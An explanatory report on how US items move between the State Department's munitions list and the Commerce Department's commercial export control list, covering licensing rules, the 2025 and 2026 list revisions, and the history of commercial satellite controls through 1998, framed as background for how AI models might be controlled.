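# How technologies move between munitions and commercial export controls, and what that predicts for AI models

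## What are the two export control lists, and what changes when an item moves?

Export controls are government rules about which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may receive them. The United States has two main systems. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department keeps the US Munitions List (USML, here "the munitions list"), which covers weapons, other military equipment and related services. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department keeps the Commerce Control List (CCL, here "the commercial list"), which covers goods with both civil and military uses and some less sensitive military equipment. The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) runs the State Department's system day to day, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Commerce Department's.

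Export lawyers use "jurisdiction" to mean which system governs an item, and "classification" to mean which list entry describes it. The jurisdiction question has come up for satellites, encryption software, night vision equipment and drones, and now comes up for AI models. With an AI model, a company might export the weights, which are the learned numbers that, together with the software that runs them, make up a trained model. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers and customers use the model over the internet.

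A move between lists matters much less for birdshot than for a satellite or a fighter engine. In August 2025, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) rule took common lead-free birdshot off the munitions list, on the grounds that it gives no critical military advantage and has no inherently military function. Birdshot is now "EAR99", the label for goods that fall under Commerce's rules but aren't on its list. Such goods usually ship without a license.

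### Two statutes with different purposes

The munitions list rests on section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act (*Control of arms exports and imports* in the U.S. Code), which lets the President control the arms trade to further "world peace and the security and foreign policy of the United States". The President has delegated this power to the Secretary of State, who designates items with the Defense Department's agreement. A buyer's intent to use an item for civilian purposes does not by itself keep it off the list, under the opening part of the ITAR (*Purpose and Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations).

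The commercial list rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) chapter lets the government use these controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as national security or foreign policy requires. The act also addresses foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get a comparable item from suppliers outside US control. It states that unilateral US controls on widely available goods are generally less effective, and it requires a process for checking whether a foreign substitute exists.

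Some terms recur throughout both systems.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States by any means, including electronically | A firm in Ohio emails a design file to Oslo |
| Reexport | Sending a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another | A British dealer ships an American sensor on to Brazil |
| Deemed export | Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | An engineer in Texas shows controlled source code to a colleague on a work visa |
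| Technical data | Under the ITAR, information that someone needs to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defense article, and software directly related to one | The drawings for a missile's tail fin |
| Defense service | Helping foreign persons to design, make, repair or use a defense article, giving them technical data, or training their forces | An American mechanic teaches a foreign air force to overhaul a fighter jet |
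| Dual-use | Having civilian uses as well as military, terrorism, mass-destruction or law-enforcement ones | An accelerometer that fits both a satellite and a ballistic missile |
| Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) | The code for an entry on the commercial list | 5D002, encryption software |

The ITAR controls defense services, so advice can need a license even if no hardware changes hands. Commerce's rules have no general equivalent. The 2018 act mostly controls items, and it covers Americans' activities that don't involve a controlled item only in specified fields, such as nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and work for foreign military intelligence services.

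An ECCN can also show that an item was once on the munitions list. A 6 as the third character marks a military entry, which traders call "600 series". Squire Patton Boggs' *ITAR Practitioner's Handbook* (2023), a law firm's guide, describes how 500- and 600-series goods moved from the munitions list in a review that began in 2011. So an item can leave the munitions list and still face controls that Commerce wrote with weapons in mind.

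### How the systems compare, in 1998 and now

The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, compared the two systems in June 1998, when senators were asking whether commercial satellites belonged under Commerce. GAO testified in *Export Controls* (1998) that State's system is designed to put security first, while Commerce's is designed to give more weight to business and implicitly accepts more risk. An older statute governed Commerce's controls then, so each of GAO's contrasts needs checking against current rules.

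Who decides on license applications has changed little since 1998. Five agencies took part in Commerce licensing that year: Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which has since merged into State. If they disagreed, a Commerce official who chaired an interagency committee normally made the first decision, and agencies could appeal as far as the President. At State, usually only State and Defense took part, and officials told GAO that State would routinely defer to Defense on security concerns. The 2018 act endorses the licensing procedures of a 1995 executive order that already governed Commerce when GAO testified. State still runs its own reviews and refers cases to Defense's technology security office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026). Commerce has a formal role in deciding whether an item belongs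 on the munitions list, but not in State's ordinary licensing of items on that list.

GAO found that neither system had ever refused a license for a satellite launch. The agencies exerted their influence through the conditions they attached, such as Defense monitors at the launch site and a Defense-approved plan for what the company could disclose.

The default rules differ most on destinations. State requires approval before a defense article goes to any country, unless an exemption applies. Commerce requires licenses for particular destinations and for stated reasons, such as nonproliferation or regional stability, and BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* says an item can fall under the EAR without needing a license. The rules now differ less for a few close allies, because the ITAR exempts many transfers to Canada and to approved users in Britain and Australia. These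 exemptions exclude some sensitive goods, including those on the international missile control list.

Exporters in 1998 preferred Commerce partly because it had deadlines. The current statute calls for "best efforts" to process license requests within 30 days, but only in a nonbinding sense of Congress. The ITAR sets time limits for deciding whether an item is on the munitions list, which is a separate decision from licensing. DDTC must give a preliminary answer within 10 working days, and an applicant without a final answer after 45 days may ask for faster handling. An executive order of April 2025 directed reforms to make arms transfers quicker and more predictable. Even with those reforms, State cannot issue a license for a large sale until Congress's review period ends, so some of the delay on large contracts is required by statute.

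That review period has become a much less clean dividing line. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) gives the current thresholds for commercially licensed sales:

- For most countries, the President must notify Congress 30 days before State licenses major defense equipment worth $14 million or more, or other defense articles and services worth $50 million or more.
- For NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand, the period is 15 days and the thresholds are $25 million and $100 million.
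- For firearms on the munitions list the threshold is $1 million, wherever they go.

These notices are routine. The State Department (2026) published a batch of 49 in February 2026. Congress has never blocked a sale by passing a resolution of disapproval, although its objections have changed the timing and contents of some sales. In 1998, a move to Commerce ended the notice requirement for most goods. Now, major defense equipment in the 600 series requires notice even under Commerce. Commerce licenses for countries that the State Department lists as supporters of terrorism can also require 30 days' notice. On the munitions side, Congress dropped the notice requirement in December 2025 for items sent under the British and Australian exemption.

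GAO's most concrete example of why the choice of list matters involves sanctions. When the United States imposed missile-related sanctions on China in 1993, State stopped approving satellite exports there, while Commerce kept permitting exports of the satellites it controlled. The sanctions law named some satellite components but not satellites themselves, and the White House let each department decide how to treat a whole satellite. The sanctions that followed the Tiananmen Square killings applied equally to both departments' satellites. State can still refuse or revoke a license whenever it thinks that "advisable", and its listed grounds include sanctions under several weapons laws. Commerce's treatment of military goods has moved closer to State's. Its rules on foreign products are strictest when 600-series parts are going to countries under a US arms embargo. For ordinary dual-use items,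 the effect of sanctions still depends on how each sanctions law defines its targets.

It is harder to judge how much weight each system gives to commerce. The statutory contrast that GAO drew still holds, and if anything the 2018 act sharpened it by requiring the government to keep evaluating how controls affect American competitiveness. Arms export policy has changed more than arms export law. A February 2026 executive order made building industrial capacity an organizing principle of US arms transfers, according to the Congressional Research Service. State licensed $226.8 billion of private arms exports in fiscal 2025, 13 percent more than the year before. The policy brings a kind of economic reasoning into the munitions system, but it mainly serves the defense industry's capacity to produce, which is a narrower interest than the civilian sales that Commerce must weigh. These interests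 can also conflict within Commerce's own system, since the 2018 act requires Commerce to deny a license if the export would significantly harm the US defense industrial base.

### American parts in foreign products

Foreign manufacturers often notice the difference between the lists most when they buy a component. Under the ITAR, a part on the munitions list, whatever its size or price, stays under State's control after someone builds it into a product that is not on the list. Traders call this the "see-through rule", because State looks through the finished product to the part inside. *Navigating the ITAR See-Through Rule*, a guide from the training firm Learn Export Compliance, says that one ITAR part in a commercial airliner makes the whole aircraft subject to the ITAR. Strictly, the regulation keeps control of the part, but the owner still needs State's approval to ship the aircraft because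 it can't be shipped without the part.

The EAR uses percentages instead. Under its de minimis ("too small to matter") rules, a foreign-made product generally falls outside Commerce's control if controlled US content makes up 25 percent or less of its value. The limit is 10 percent for the most heavily restricted countries, such as Iran and Cuba. Under BIS calculation rules, US content counts only if it would itself need a license for the destination and isn't eligible for a license exception. The same US component can therefore count toward the limit for one customer but not for another.

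The limit is generally zero for 600-series parts in a foreign product going to a country under a US arms embargo. Foreign encryption technology that incorporates controlled US encryption technology stays under the EAR at any percentage, and so does some chipmaking equipment. A separate rule covers certain foreign goods that are the direct product of US technology or software, even if they contain no American parts.

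BIS's *De minimis & Direct Product Rules* guide describes how some munitions-list parts pass to Commerce's control, under a note in the munitions list, once a manufacturer has built them into a larger product. These parts always count as controlled content. BIS's 2015 *De minimis Rules Guidelines* list their de minimis limit as zero for arms-embargoed countries and 25 percent elsewhere.

### One component under both sets of rules

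Suppose a company in Ohio sells a $20,000 circuit board to a British firm that plans to resell it.

If the board is on the munitions list, the Ohio company must first register with DDTC and pay a fee, even if it never exports the board. To export it, the company then applies for a license, unless both firms and the board qualify for the British exemption. A sale this small needs no notice to Congress. The license lasts four years, and American embassy staff may later visit the buyer to check where the board went. If the British firm finds a customer in Brazil, it needs DDTC's approval for the reexport, and it may apply for that itself. Selling to another British company is a "retransfer" and also needs approval, unless an exemption applies. If the firm instead builds the board into a $100,000 weather radar, the see-through rule means the board is still controlled, so the radar cannot go to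 Brazil without State's consent.

Now suppose the board is an ordinary dual-use item on the commercial list. The Ohio company does not have to register. It finds the board's ECCN and checks whether that entry requires a license for Britain. Many entries do not, and if this one does, Commerce may not charge for the application. The board remains under the EAR wherever it goes because it is of US origin, but a resale to Brazil needs a license only if the ECCN requires one there or if the particular buyer or use is restricted. When the board is built into the $100,000 radar, controlled content makes up at most 20 percent of the radar's value. That is under the 25 percent limit for Brazil, so the EAR do not cover a radar going there. A radar going to Iran would exceed the 10 percent limit if the board needs a license for Iran.

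If the board is in the 600 series, the Brazilian sale of the radar still generally falls under the 25 percent limit. A sale to China generally does not, because China is under a US arms embargo and the limit there is zero. The 600 series is much looser for the British firm than the munitions list, but the firm still has to know where each radar is going before it can promise delivery.

### The shared international lists

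Many of the items on the American lists are also on other countries' lists, because governments negotiate common lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from July 1996, has 42 member states and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. The Missile Technology Control Regime began in April 1987 as a policy statement by seven governments, and more have joined since. Its annex lists missile-related equipment, software and technology, and matching entries on the American munitions list are marked "(MT)".

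In both bodies, members agree on what to control, but each government issues the licenses and decides under its own law who may buy. Governments also interpret the shared text for themselves. During the 2025 revision of the munitions list, a commenter argued that Wassenaar's munitions list already covers improvised explosive devices. The State Department replied that the entry covers devices specially designed for military use, and declined to add improvised ones.

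The shared lists still influence American decisions. When the State Department decides whether an item missing from the munitions list gives a critical military or intelligence advantage, the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to consider other nations' controls, including Wassenaar's. The 2018 act requires the Secretary of State to propose international controls on new technologies that the government identifies as essential to national security. If the relevant international body has not adopted them after three years, the responsible American agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping the control unilaterally.

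## How does an item legally move from one list to the other?

Almost every move between the lists starts with a change to the munitions list. The EAR cover nearly everything that the ITAR and a few specialized agencies do not, so an item that leaves the munitions list falls under Commerce's rules automatically. BIS often publishes a companion rule that gives the item an ECCN. Otherwise the item falls under whichever existing entry describes it, or under EAR99 if none does. Commerce cannot remove an item from the munitions list itself. The State Department warns that exporters may not cite a BIS classification as evidence that a product falls under the EAR.

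There are four legal routes.

| Route | Who starts it | Who can stop it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the munitions list | State Department | Defense Department, by withholding agreement; Congress, by passing a law | 30 days' notice to Congress before a removal; in practice, 45 days to about two years from first publication to effect |
| Commodity jurisdiction ruling | Usually the manufacturer | State, after consulting Defense and Commerce | A preliminary answer in 10 working days; no fixed limit for the final one |
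| Presidential order | The President | Congress, by passing a law | The order can be immediate, but a removal still needs 30 days' notice |
| Act of Congress | Members of Congress | The President, by a veto that Congress can override | No set time |

### Review and notice to Congress

Section 38(f) of the Arms Export Control Act requires the President to review the munitions list periodically for items that "no longer warrant export controls". The State Department conducts these reviews and finds candidates for removal through public feedback, talks with other agencies, rulings on individual products and its own monitoring of technology.

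The President may not remove an item from the munitions list until 30 days after notifying the foreign affairs committees of the House and Senate, and the notice must describe any controls that will replace the old ones. Congress put this requirement into its current form in 2002, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Because it applies only to removals, the State Department can add an item without waiting for Congress, which makes tightening a control somewhat easier than loosening one.

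The Congressional Record's *Arms Export Control Act Notification* (2019) reproduces a notice about moving most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns to Commerce. The package contained the final text of three munitions-list categories, a marked-up comparison with the old text, Commerce's companion rule and a summary of the controls on major defense equipment. Senators could see line by line that State was removing ordinary rifles and pistols up to .50 caliber from its list and keeping machine guns, silencers and magazines that hold more than 50 rounds.

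The 30 days are a waiting period that does not lead to a vote. Section 38(f) uses the same procedure as notices about shifting budget funds, and by custom departments try to settle committee leaders' objections before they go ahead. Senator Robert Menendez, then the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, announced a hold on the firearms transfer in February 2019. State sent the committee another notice that November and published its final rule in January 2020, about 20 months after proposing it. An administration can evidently proceed despite a committee's objections, and then only a new law would stop it.

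Courts are even less of an obstacle. Section 38(h) bars judicial review of decisions to designate items as defense articles. In *Washington v. State Department* (2021), a federal appeals court interpreted that bar to cover removals too, and it lifted an injunction that had kept files for 3D-printed guns on the munitions list. The State Department's rules are also exempt from the usual duty to take public comments, because they involve a military or foreign affairs function, although the department often asks for them anyway.

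### A ruling on one product

A company unsure which system governs its product can ask DDTC for a commodity jurisdiction ruling without registering first. Under *General Policies and Processes* in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, State consults Defense and Commerce and considers the product's form, fit, function, performance and history. An applicant who loses can ask a deputy assistant secretary to reconsider, which takes up to 30 days, and can then appeal to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs.

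The State Department's *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026) estimates 300 requests, each requiring about four hours of paperwork. Anyone may file in principle, but State normally accepts requests only from the original manufacturer or someone it has authorized. Members of the public objected that this stops citizens from flagging weapons they think are leaving the country without a license, and State replied that they should submit a tip instead.

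Under the eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, a ruling that a product belongs under Commerce lasts until State amends the list or issues a new ruling. A company can also use the procedure to ask State to release a product that is plainly on the munitions list, but the eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction* section still requires 30 days' notice to Congress.

The procedure can also move a product the other way. If State decides that an unlisted product gives a critical military or intelligence advantage, it can place the product in Category XXI until it amends the proper part of the list. The director of DDTC's policy office makes that decision. This is probably the quickest way for a new technology to become a munition, since it doesn't require a new rule or a notice to Congress.

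### Presidential orders and acts of Congress

A President can order a move directly, as Bill Clinton did for encryption in 1996, because the State Department's power over the list is delegated from the President. A President could also overrule Defense, because the requirement for Defense to concur comes from an executive order and the Code of Federal Regulations. But the 30-day notice still applies to the President, and State and Commerce still have to amend their rules, so an order is most useful for settling disputes between departments.

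Congress can set an item's jurisdiction by statute. It did this with commercial satellites in 1998, and State could not move them off the munitions list until Congress changed the law. More often, Congress attaches conditions to moves that the executive branch has already made. For example, when major defense equipment that has moved to the 600 series is exported, section 38 obliges the government to require that nobody later modify it into a defense article. The President can make an exception by finding that the modification is in the national interest and notifying Congress.

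### What belongs on the munitions list

The State Department now keeps an item on the munitions list if it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage" or, in the case of weapons, has "an inherently military function". In January 2025 the department applied the "inherently military" test only to firearms, but by August it had extended it to weapons more broadly. That test appears in the department's explanations of its rules, but the general policy in the ITAR mentions only the critical advantage. The ITAR define neither phrase.

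An older version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policy on designating and determining defense articles and services* gave more weight to civilian use. It covered items built or adapted for military use if they had no "predominant civil applications" and no civilian equivalent. It also covered military items with civilian uses if their military or intelligence significance made control necessary.

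Under the current test, a large civilian market does not by itself get an item off the munitions list. State says that it looks at an item's effect or utility "rather than its market prevalence or economic value", and that it does not know how widely available the items are worldwide. Yet when State explains particular removals, it often mentions civilian use and foreign competitors. These positions are compatible if State treats availability as evidence that an item gives little military advantage, since an army gains little from equipment that its opponents can easily buy. State still has a lot of discretion to decide how much availability is enough.

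### "Specially designed" and the order of review

Many entries do not name every part that they control. They cover parts "specially designed" for a listed weapon, and the eCFR's *Specially designed* section defines the term in two steps. An item is provisionally specially designed if its development gave it the properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that an entry controls, or if it is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use with a defense article. Parts and software then escape if any of these is true:

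- A commodity jurisdiction ruling has placed the item under the EAR.
- It is basic hardware, such as a screw, washer, spring or wire.
- It matches, in function, performance, form and fit, an item used in a product that has reached production and that the munitions list does not name.
- Its developers knew that it would go into both munitions-list products and others.
- Its developers made it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

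The last two escapes depend on documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts, so a company that kept none cannot use them, however ordinary its part is. Before this definition, the National Law Review explained, any item modified even minimally for a military product counted as a defense article. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* applies a parallel definition to the commercial list.

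The munitions list has a catch-all for parts specially designed for certain advanced aircraft, including the F-22 and F-35 but not the F-16. A part common to the F-35 and F-16 therefore falls outside the catch-all, while a part common only to the F-35 and F-22 can fall within it.

An exporter checks the munitions list first, looking for an entry that names the item and then for a catch-all entry that covers it. If both fit, the named entry applies. If neither fits, the exporter checks the commercial list, starting with the 600 series and then moving to the ordinary dual-use entries. An item that matches no entry on either list is EAR99. This order prevents an exporter from choosing a lenient dual-use entry for an item that a military entry also covers.

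### Export Control Reform, 2009 to 2016

Most of these procedures date from Export Control Reform, which the Obama administration began with a review in August 2009. The administration aimed to eventually create one control list and one licensing agency. Congress never passed the legislation this required, so the lasting result was a rewrite of the two existing lists.

The reform program replaced broad catch-alls with "positive lists" that name items or set measurable limits. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013), the program's first final rule, did this for military aircraft. The old category controlled parts designed or modified for a defense article, regardless of their military significance. The new one named the kinds of parts that were still militarily significant and kept a catch-all mainly for parts of aircraft with stealth features.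 For example, it controlled certain lithium-ion batteries only above 28 volts, and strategic airlifters only if they had a roll-on/roll-off ramp. Other parts specially designed for military aircraft moved to Commerce's 600 series.

Companies argued over individual entries, and 31 parties commented on the aircraft proposal. One asked for folding wings to be removed from the munitions list because a firm had developed them for commercial use. The State Department refused because nobody had sold any. The change took almost two years, from the proposal in November 2011 until the rule took effect in October 2013.

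The 600 series let State hand minor military parts to Commerce without having them controlled like civilian goods. The last two digits of each entry's number generally follow the Wassenaar munitions list, so military aircraft, Wassenaar's category 10, are in 9A610. Items in the series generally need a license for every country except Canada, but an exception allows many unlicensed shipments to governments in a few dozen friendly countries. Commerce generally refuses licenses for countries under a US arms embargo.

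By the end of 2016, the State Department had revised 18 of the list's 21 categories. It revised the other three, which cover firearms, artillery and ammunition, in a January 2020 rule. Categories are a better measure of the program's scale than items, because the old catch-all entries never listed the parts they covered.

Positive lists make it clearer to exporters what the government controls, but they go out of date. The State Department still uses many descriptive entries because a manufacturer could escape controls based on model numbers by renaming or slightly altering a product.

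### How Commerce controls items on neither list

An item on neither list is normally EAR99, so Commerce needs only a reason to require a license for it. Commerce has three main tools for technologies that the lists do not yet cover.

The slowest route is the emerging-technology power in the 2018 act (50 U.S.C. 4817). An interagency process identifies "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing controls do not already cover. The process must consider development abroad, the likely effect of controls on American research, and whether controls would limit the technology's spread. It must also include a period for public comment. Commerce then sets the controls. At a minimum, it must normally require a license for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo.

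BIS can act faster by using a temporary entry in the 0Y521 series, which it created in 2012. The series covers unlisted items that give the United States at least a "significant" military or intelligence advantage, or that BIS wants to control for foreign policy reasons. "Significant" is a lower threshold than State's "critical", so Commerce can control a technology that would not qualify as a munition. The Y is replaced by a letter for the type of item, so software goes in 0D521. State and Defense must agree to each entry. An entry lasts one year, and BIS can extend it twice, a year at a time, if the government has proposed an international control. Any extension beyond three years requires a specific finding by a senior Commerce official. BIS used the series in 2020 for geospatial software.

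The fastest tool is the "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that specified exports now need a license because of the risk of a restricted use or user. BIS can give the notice orally and follow it with a letter within two working days. Outsiders may not learn of the letter unless the company discloses it. The chipmaker Nvidia disclosed its letter in August 2022, when BIS restricted sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. BIS issued broader public rules that October. BIS also sent a letter to the AI developer Anthropic in 2026. A letter can fill a gap in the existing controls within days, but it binds only the recipient. A competitor with a similar product can keep selling until it gets its own letter or BIS publishes a rule.

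### The 2025 revision

The 2025 revision of the munitions list moved items in both directions. The State Department published an interim rule in January 2025, took comments, and put the final version into effect on September 15. The department allowed 240 days for the change, compared with 180 for the whole-category revisions of Export Control Reform. Companies with State Department licenses for items leaving the list could generally keep using those licenses for up to three years.

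The largest group of removals involved equipment that protects satellite navigation from interference. Controlled reception pattern antennas combine several antenna elements to strengthen signals from wanted directions and suppress jamming from others. State found that certain anti-jam antennas no longer gave a critical military advantage. Civilian users increasingly wanted them to make GPS more reliable, no international agreement controlled them, and other producing countries did not treat them as munitions. A federal advisory board on navigation had also recommended their removal.

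State removed these antennas from several entries if they were for positioning, navigation and timing. It narrowed the entries for other antennas by changing the technical limits. One entry had covered antennas that switched beams in under 50 milliseconds and now covers only those that switch in under one millisecond. Another limit, on how quickly an antenna adapts to block interference, fell from one second to one millisecond.

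A commenter noticed that, under the interim rule, an entry on measuring a signal's direction still covered navigation antennas, and State realized that a broad entry for counter-jamming equipment might defeat the purpose of the change. The final rule fixed both problems and removed anti-jam and anti-spoofing systems for satellite navigation from the counter-jamming entry. Another entry still covers some military anti-jam systems, so an exporter cannot assume that every anti-jam device has moved to Commerce.

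The same revision added large underwater drones. The new entry covers uncrewed, untethered vessels that weigh more than 3,000 pounds fully loaded and can operate without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles. State explained each number:

- **3,000 pounds** is the smallest size that would allow significant weaponization, with torpedoes or naval mines for instance, based on an estimate of how the technology will develop.
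- **24 hours** is roughly how long the information behind a military or intelligence mission stays useful.
- **70 nautical miles** is about how far a vessel travels in 24 hours at three knots.

Three commenters pointed out that oceanographers and the oil and gas industry already use drones of this kind, including some of the Norwegian firm Kongsberg's HUGIN models. State agreed that the drones had civilian uses but kept the entry, because a buyer could easily turn one into a weapon or a surveillance platform. Instead, it offered a license exemption that lets vessels up to 8,000 pounds go abroad temporarily for research, resource exploration, infrastructure work or search and rescue, as long as no foreign person gains ownership or control. Under the older policy, the civilian market might have been an argument against listing the drones at all, but here it affected only how strictly State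 controls them.

### The 2026 rule on protected civil aircraft

On August 28, 2026, the State Department published a rule on civil aircraft fitted with missile defenses. Airlines use these aircraft in dangerous areas, and governments use them to carry heads of state. The equipment detects an incoming missile and directs infrared energy at it to disrupt its guidance. Because this equipment is on the munitions list, modifying an airliner to carry it had made the whole aircraft a defense article. An American mechanic who helped a foreign operator repair even the brakes was therefore providing a defense service.

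State moved the aircraft to Commerce's list and kept the defensive equipment on the munitions list. It reasoned that the equipment only protected an otherwise civil aircraft, and that ordinary maintenance gave no critical military advantage. It added that such maintenance was widely available abroad, where governments did not regulate it in the same way, so the old rule put American firms at a disadvantage. State believed the equipment itself still gave a critical advantage, even in civilian hands.

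The change applies only to crewed aircraft that began as certified civil airplanes, and the defensive equipment must be protected against tampering. Working on that equipment for a foreign operator, or helping to modify an airplane to carry it, is still a defense service.

Even after the aircraft moved, the equipment inside would still have made many foreign trips controlled reexports under the see-through rule. State therefore exempted temporary visits to the United States, as well as certain flights between foreign countries if it had already licensed the equipment's export. It set the rule to take effect 45 days after publication and asked for comments within 30 days, so companies could object before the change took effect, but State had already made its decision.

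## Why have commercial satellites changed lists so often?

Commercial communications satellites have moved between the two lists four times. Some went from State to Commerce in 1992, and the rest followed in 1996. Congress returned them all to State in 1999, and most went back to Commerce in 2014. Disputes about China and about which department should have the final say explain more of the moves than changes in satellite technology do.

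Commercial satellites relay television, telephone calls and data, and often military traffic. Security officials also worry about launches, because the technology for joining a satellite to its rocket resembles ballistic missile technology, as GAO told the Senate in 1998. Both use separation mechanisms and attitude control systems, which keep a craft pointing the right way. Planning a launch takes months of meetings between the satellite's manufacturer and the launch company, so engineers can give away missile know-how even if nobody tampers with the satellite.

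From 1976, the US government generally treated commercial satellites as defense articles, according to Hoffner's *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (2020), a paper from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). By the 1980s, American manufacturers wanted more launches than domestic sites could provide. In 1988, President Reagan proposed letting them use Chinese rockets, and a January 1989 agreement allowed nine such launches through 1994. After the Tiananmen Square killings that June, Congress suspended satellite exports for launch on Chinese rockets, but allowed the President to waive the suspension in the national interest.

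### Two transfers to Commerce, 1992 and 1996

In November 1990, President George H. W. Bush ordered dual-use items removed from the munitions list unless removing them would jeopardize significant national security interests. The aim was to match the industrial list of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies coordinated their controls during the Cold War. That industrial list included commercial communications satellites.

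State led a review with Defense, Commerce and other agencies from December 1990 to April 1992. In October 1992, State issued a rule that moved communications satellites to Commerce's control only if they had none of nine militarily sensitive characteristics. Each characteristic counted only above certain performance limits.

| Characteristic | What it does | Military value |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-jam capability | Makes an antenna less sensitive in the direction of interference | Keeps communications open in a crisis |
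| Narrow-beam antenna | Covers a spot about 200 nautical miles across or less | Can serve as a sensitive listening device |
| Crosslinks | Pass data between satellites without a ground station | Give global coverage that is very hard to intercept |
| Baseband processing | Switches frequencies on board | Helps resist jamming |
| Encryption devices | Scramble signals and data | Stop outsiders from taking control of the satellite |
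| Radiation-hardened devices | Protect circuits from natural and man-made radiation | May let electronics survive a nuclear explosion |
| Propulsion system | Changes the satellite's orbit rapidly | Moves it to cover new areas of interest |
| Pointing accuracy | Makes the signal harder to intercept | Improves intelligence gathering |
| Kick motors | Deliver the satellite to its orbital slot | Allow military maneuvers if they can restart |

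State also kept control of satellite parts and ground equipment, although a company could include them in an application to Commerce if it needed them for a particular launch. Commerce complained that this only partly carried out the President's order.

The two sides disagreed about what makes something a munition. Commerce and the manufacturers argued that satellites for commercial customers were not munitions. The manufacturers added that some of the nine characteristics were no longer unique to military satellites. They also wanted Commerce's deadlines and hoped to avoid missile sanctions and notices to Congress. State and Defense replied that the customer's purpose did not matter, because the munitions list depended on how sensitive an item was and whether it was designed for military use.

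The Clinton administration reopened the question in September 1993, when an interagency trade committee promised to speed up the transfer of dual-use items. In April 1995, State formed a technical group with members from Defense, Commerce, NASA and the intelligence agencies. After the group reported that October, the Secretary of State approved a plan to narrow State's jurisdiction over the remaining satellites but refused to end it. GAO described the plan as consistent with the group's findings.

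Commerce appealed to the National Security Council and the President. In March 1996, President Clinton overruled State and gave Commerce control over exports of all commercial communications satellites and of technology for the hot sections of jet engines. According to *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*, in Arms Control Today, the reasons were chiefly commercial, but the administration was also using space cooperation as an incentive for China to tighten its controls on missile technology.

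Commerce accepted extra safeguards to win over State and Defense. Under a December 1995 executive order, it already had to refer all license applications to the other four agencies in its licensing process. It also agreed to require a license to export sensitive satellites to any destination, and to decide those applications by a majority vote of the five agencies instead of letting its own official make the first decision. The departments published the rules in October and November 1996.

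The safeguards left some gaps. Defense now had to persuade a majority of the agencies or appeal to a cabinet-level board, and no agency had made such an appeal in recent years. A company no longer needed a license to market a satellite abroad. Commerce also had no separate category for satellite technical data, and it told one large manufacturer that some data needed no individual license. That mattered because Defense could not send monitors to technical meetings it did not know about. The less sensitive satellites that had moved earlier received none of the new safeguards.

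### The launch failures and the backlash

Chinese Long March rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in 1992, 1995 and 1996. Hughes had built the first two satellites, and Space Systems/Loral had built the third, Intelsat 708. The third rocket tilted as it left the tower on February 15, 1996 and hit a nearby village, killing or injuring more than a hundred people, according to *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (Lamb, 2005), a University of Maryland study of the politics involved. After each failure, the manufacturer investigated and shared technical information with Chinese engineers. Launch insurers encouraged this because they wanted to know that the fault could be fixed.

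After the Intelsat crash, an insurance broker refused to cover more launches until the Chinese launch company explained the failure. The company formed a review committee that included engineers from Loral, Hughes, Intelsat and Daimler-Benz Aerospace, as well as retired experts from two other aerospace firms. No US government official took part.

The engineers were accused of helping China improve its nuclear missiles as well as its commercial rockets. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) says a Defense Department investigation indicated that the committee's report had probably led China to the cause of the crash. A House select committee under Representative Christopher Cox concluded that Loral and Hughes had committed "a serious export control violation" by performing a defense service without a license. US officials later fined Loral,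 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, tens of millions of dollars for unlicensed defense services. The fines did not establish how much, if at all, Chinese missiles improved.

The 1996 transfer to Commerce almost certainly did not cause these disclosures, though some members of Congress blamed it. Two of the three failures happened before 1996, and the Intelsat rocket crashed a month before Clinton's decision and about eight months before the new rules. Arms Control Today also places the Loral and Hughes incident before the transfer, although Hoffner puts the crash after it. Commerce's rules would not have permitted the disclosures anyway. Even for a satellite under a Commerce license, a company needed State's approval to discuss anything beyond the basic data for attaching the satellite to the rocket, and diagnosing a failed rocket goes well beyond that.

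The earlier, partial transfer is harder to rule out as a contributing cause. Commerce already controlled some satellites by 1995, and its unclear treatment of technical data could have left companies unsure what they needed permission for. Supporters of State control could also argue that the failures had revealed a weakness, whatever its cause. Manufacturers and insurers had a strong commercial interest in fixing Chinese rockets, and Commerce's system gave Defense less power to stop them.

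Lamb attributes the reaction in Congress to three simultaneous fights. Supporters of trade with China were arguing with those who wanted to contain China, State was competing with Commerce for jurisdiction, and congressional Republicans were trying to damage Clinton. In Lamb's account, the impeachment proceedings made it politically impossible for the administration to oppose the satellite provisions. The Cox Committee's findings reinforced the case for strict controls, but its public report came out in May 1999, after the law had taken effect.

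### The 1998 statute

Congress put the reversal in the annual defense bill, which Clinton signed on October 17, 1998. Commerce officials had warned of a veto, but the White House accepted the bill after negotiators dropped a House proposal to ban all satellite exports to China. Clinton objected that the change was unnecessary and "could hamper the U.S. satellite industry". He urged Congress to pass a corrective law before the change took effect, but Congress did not.

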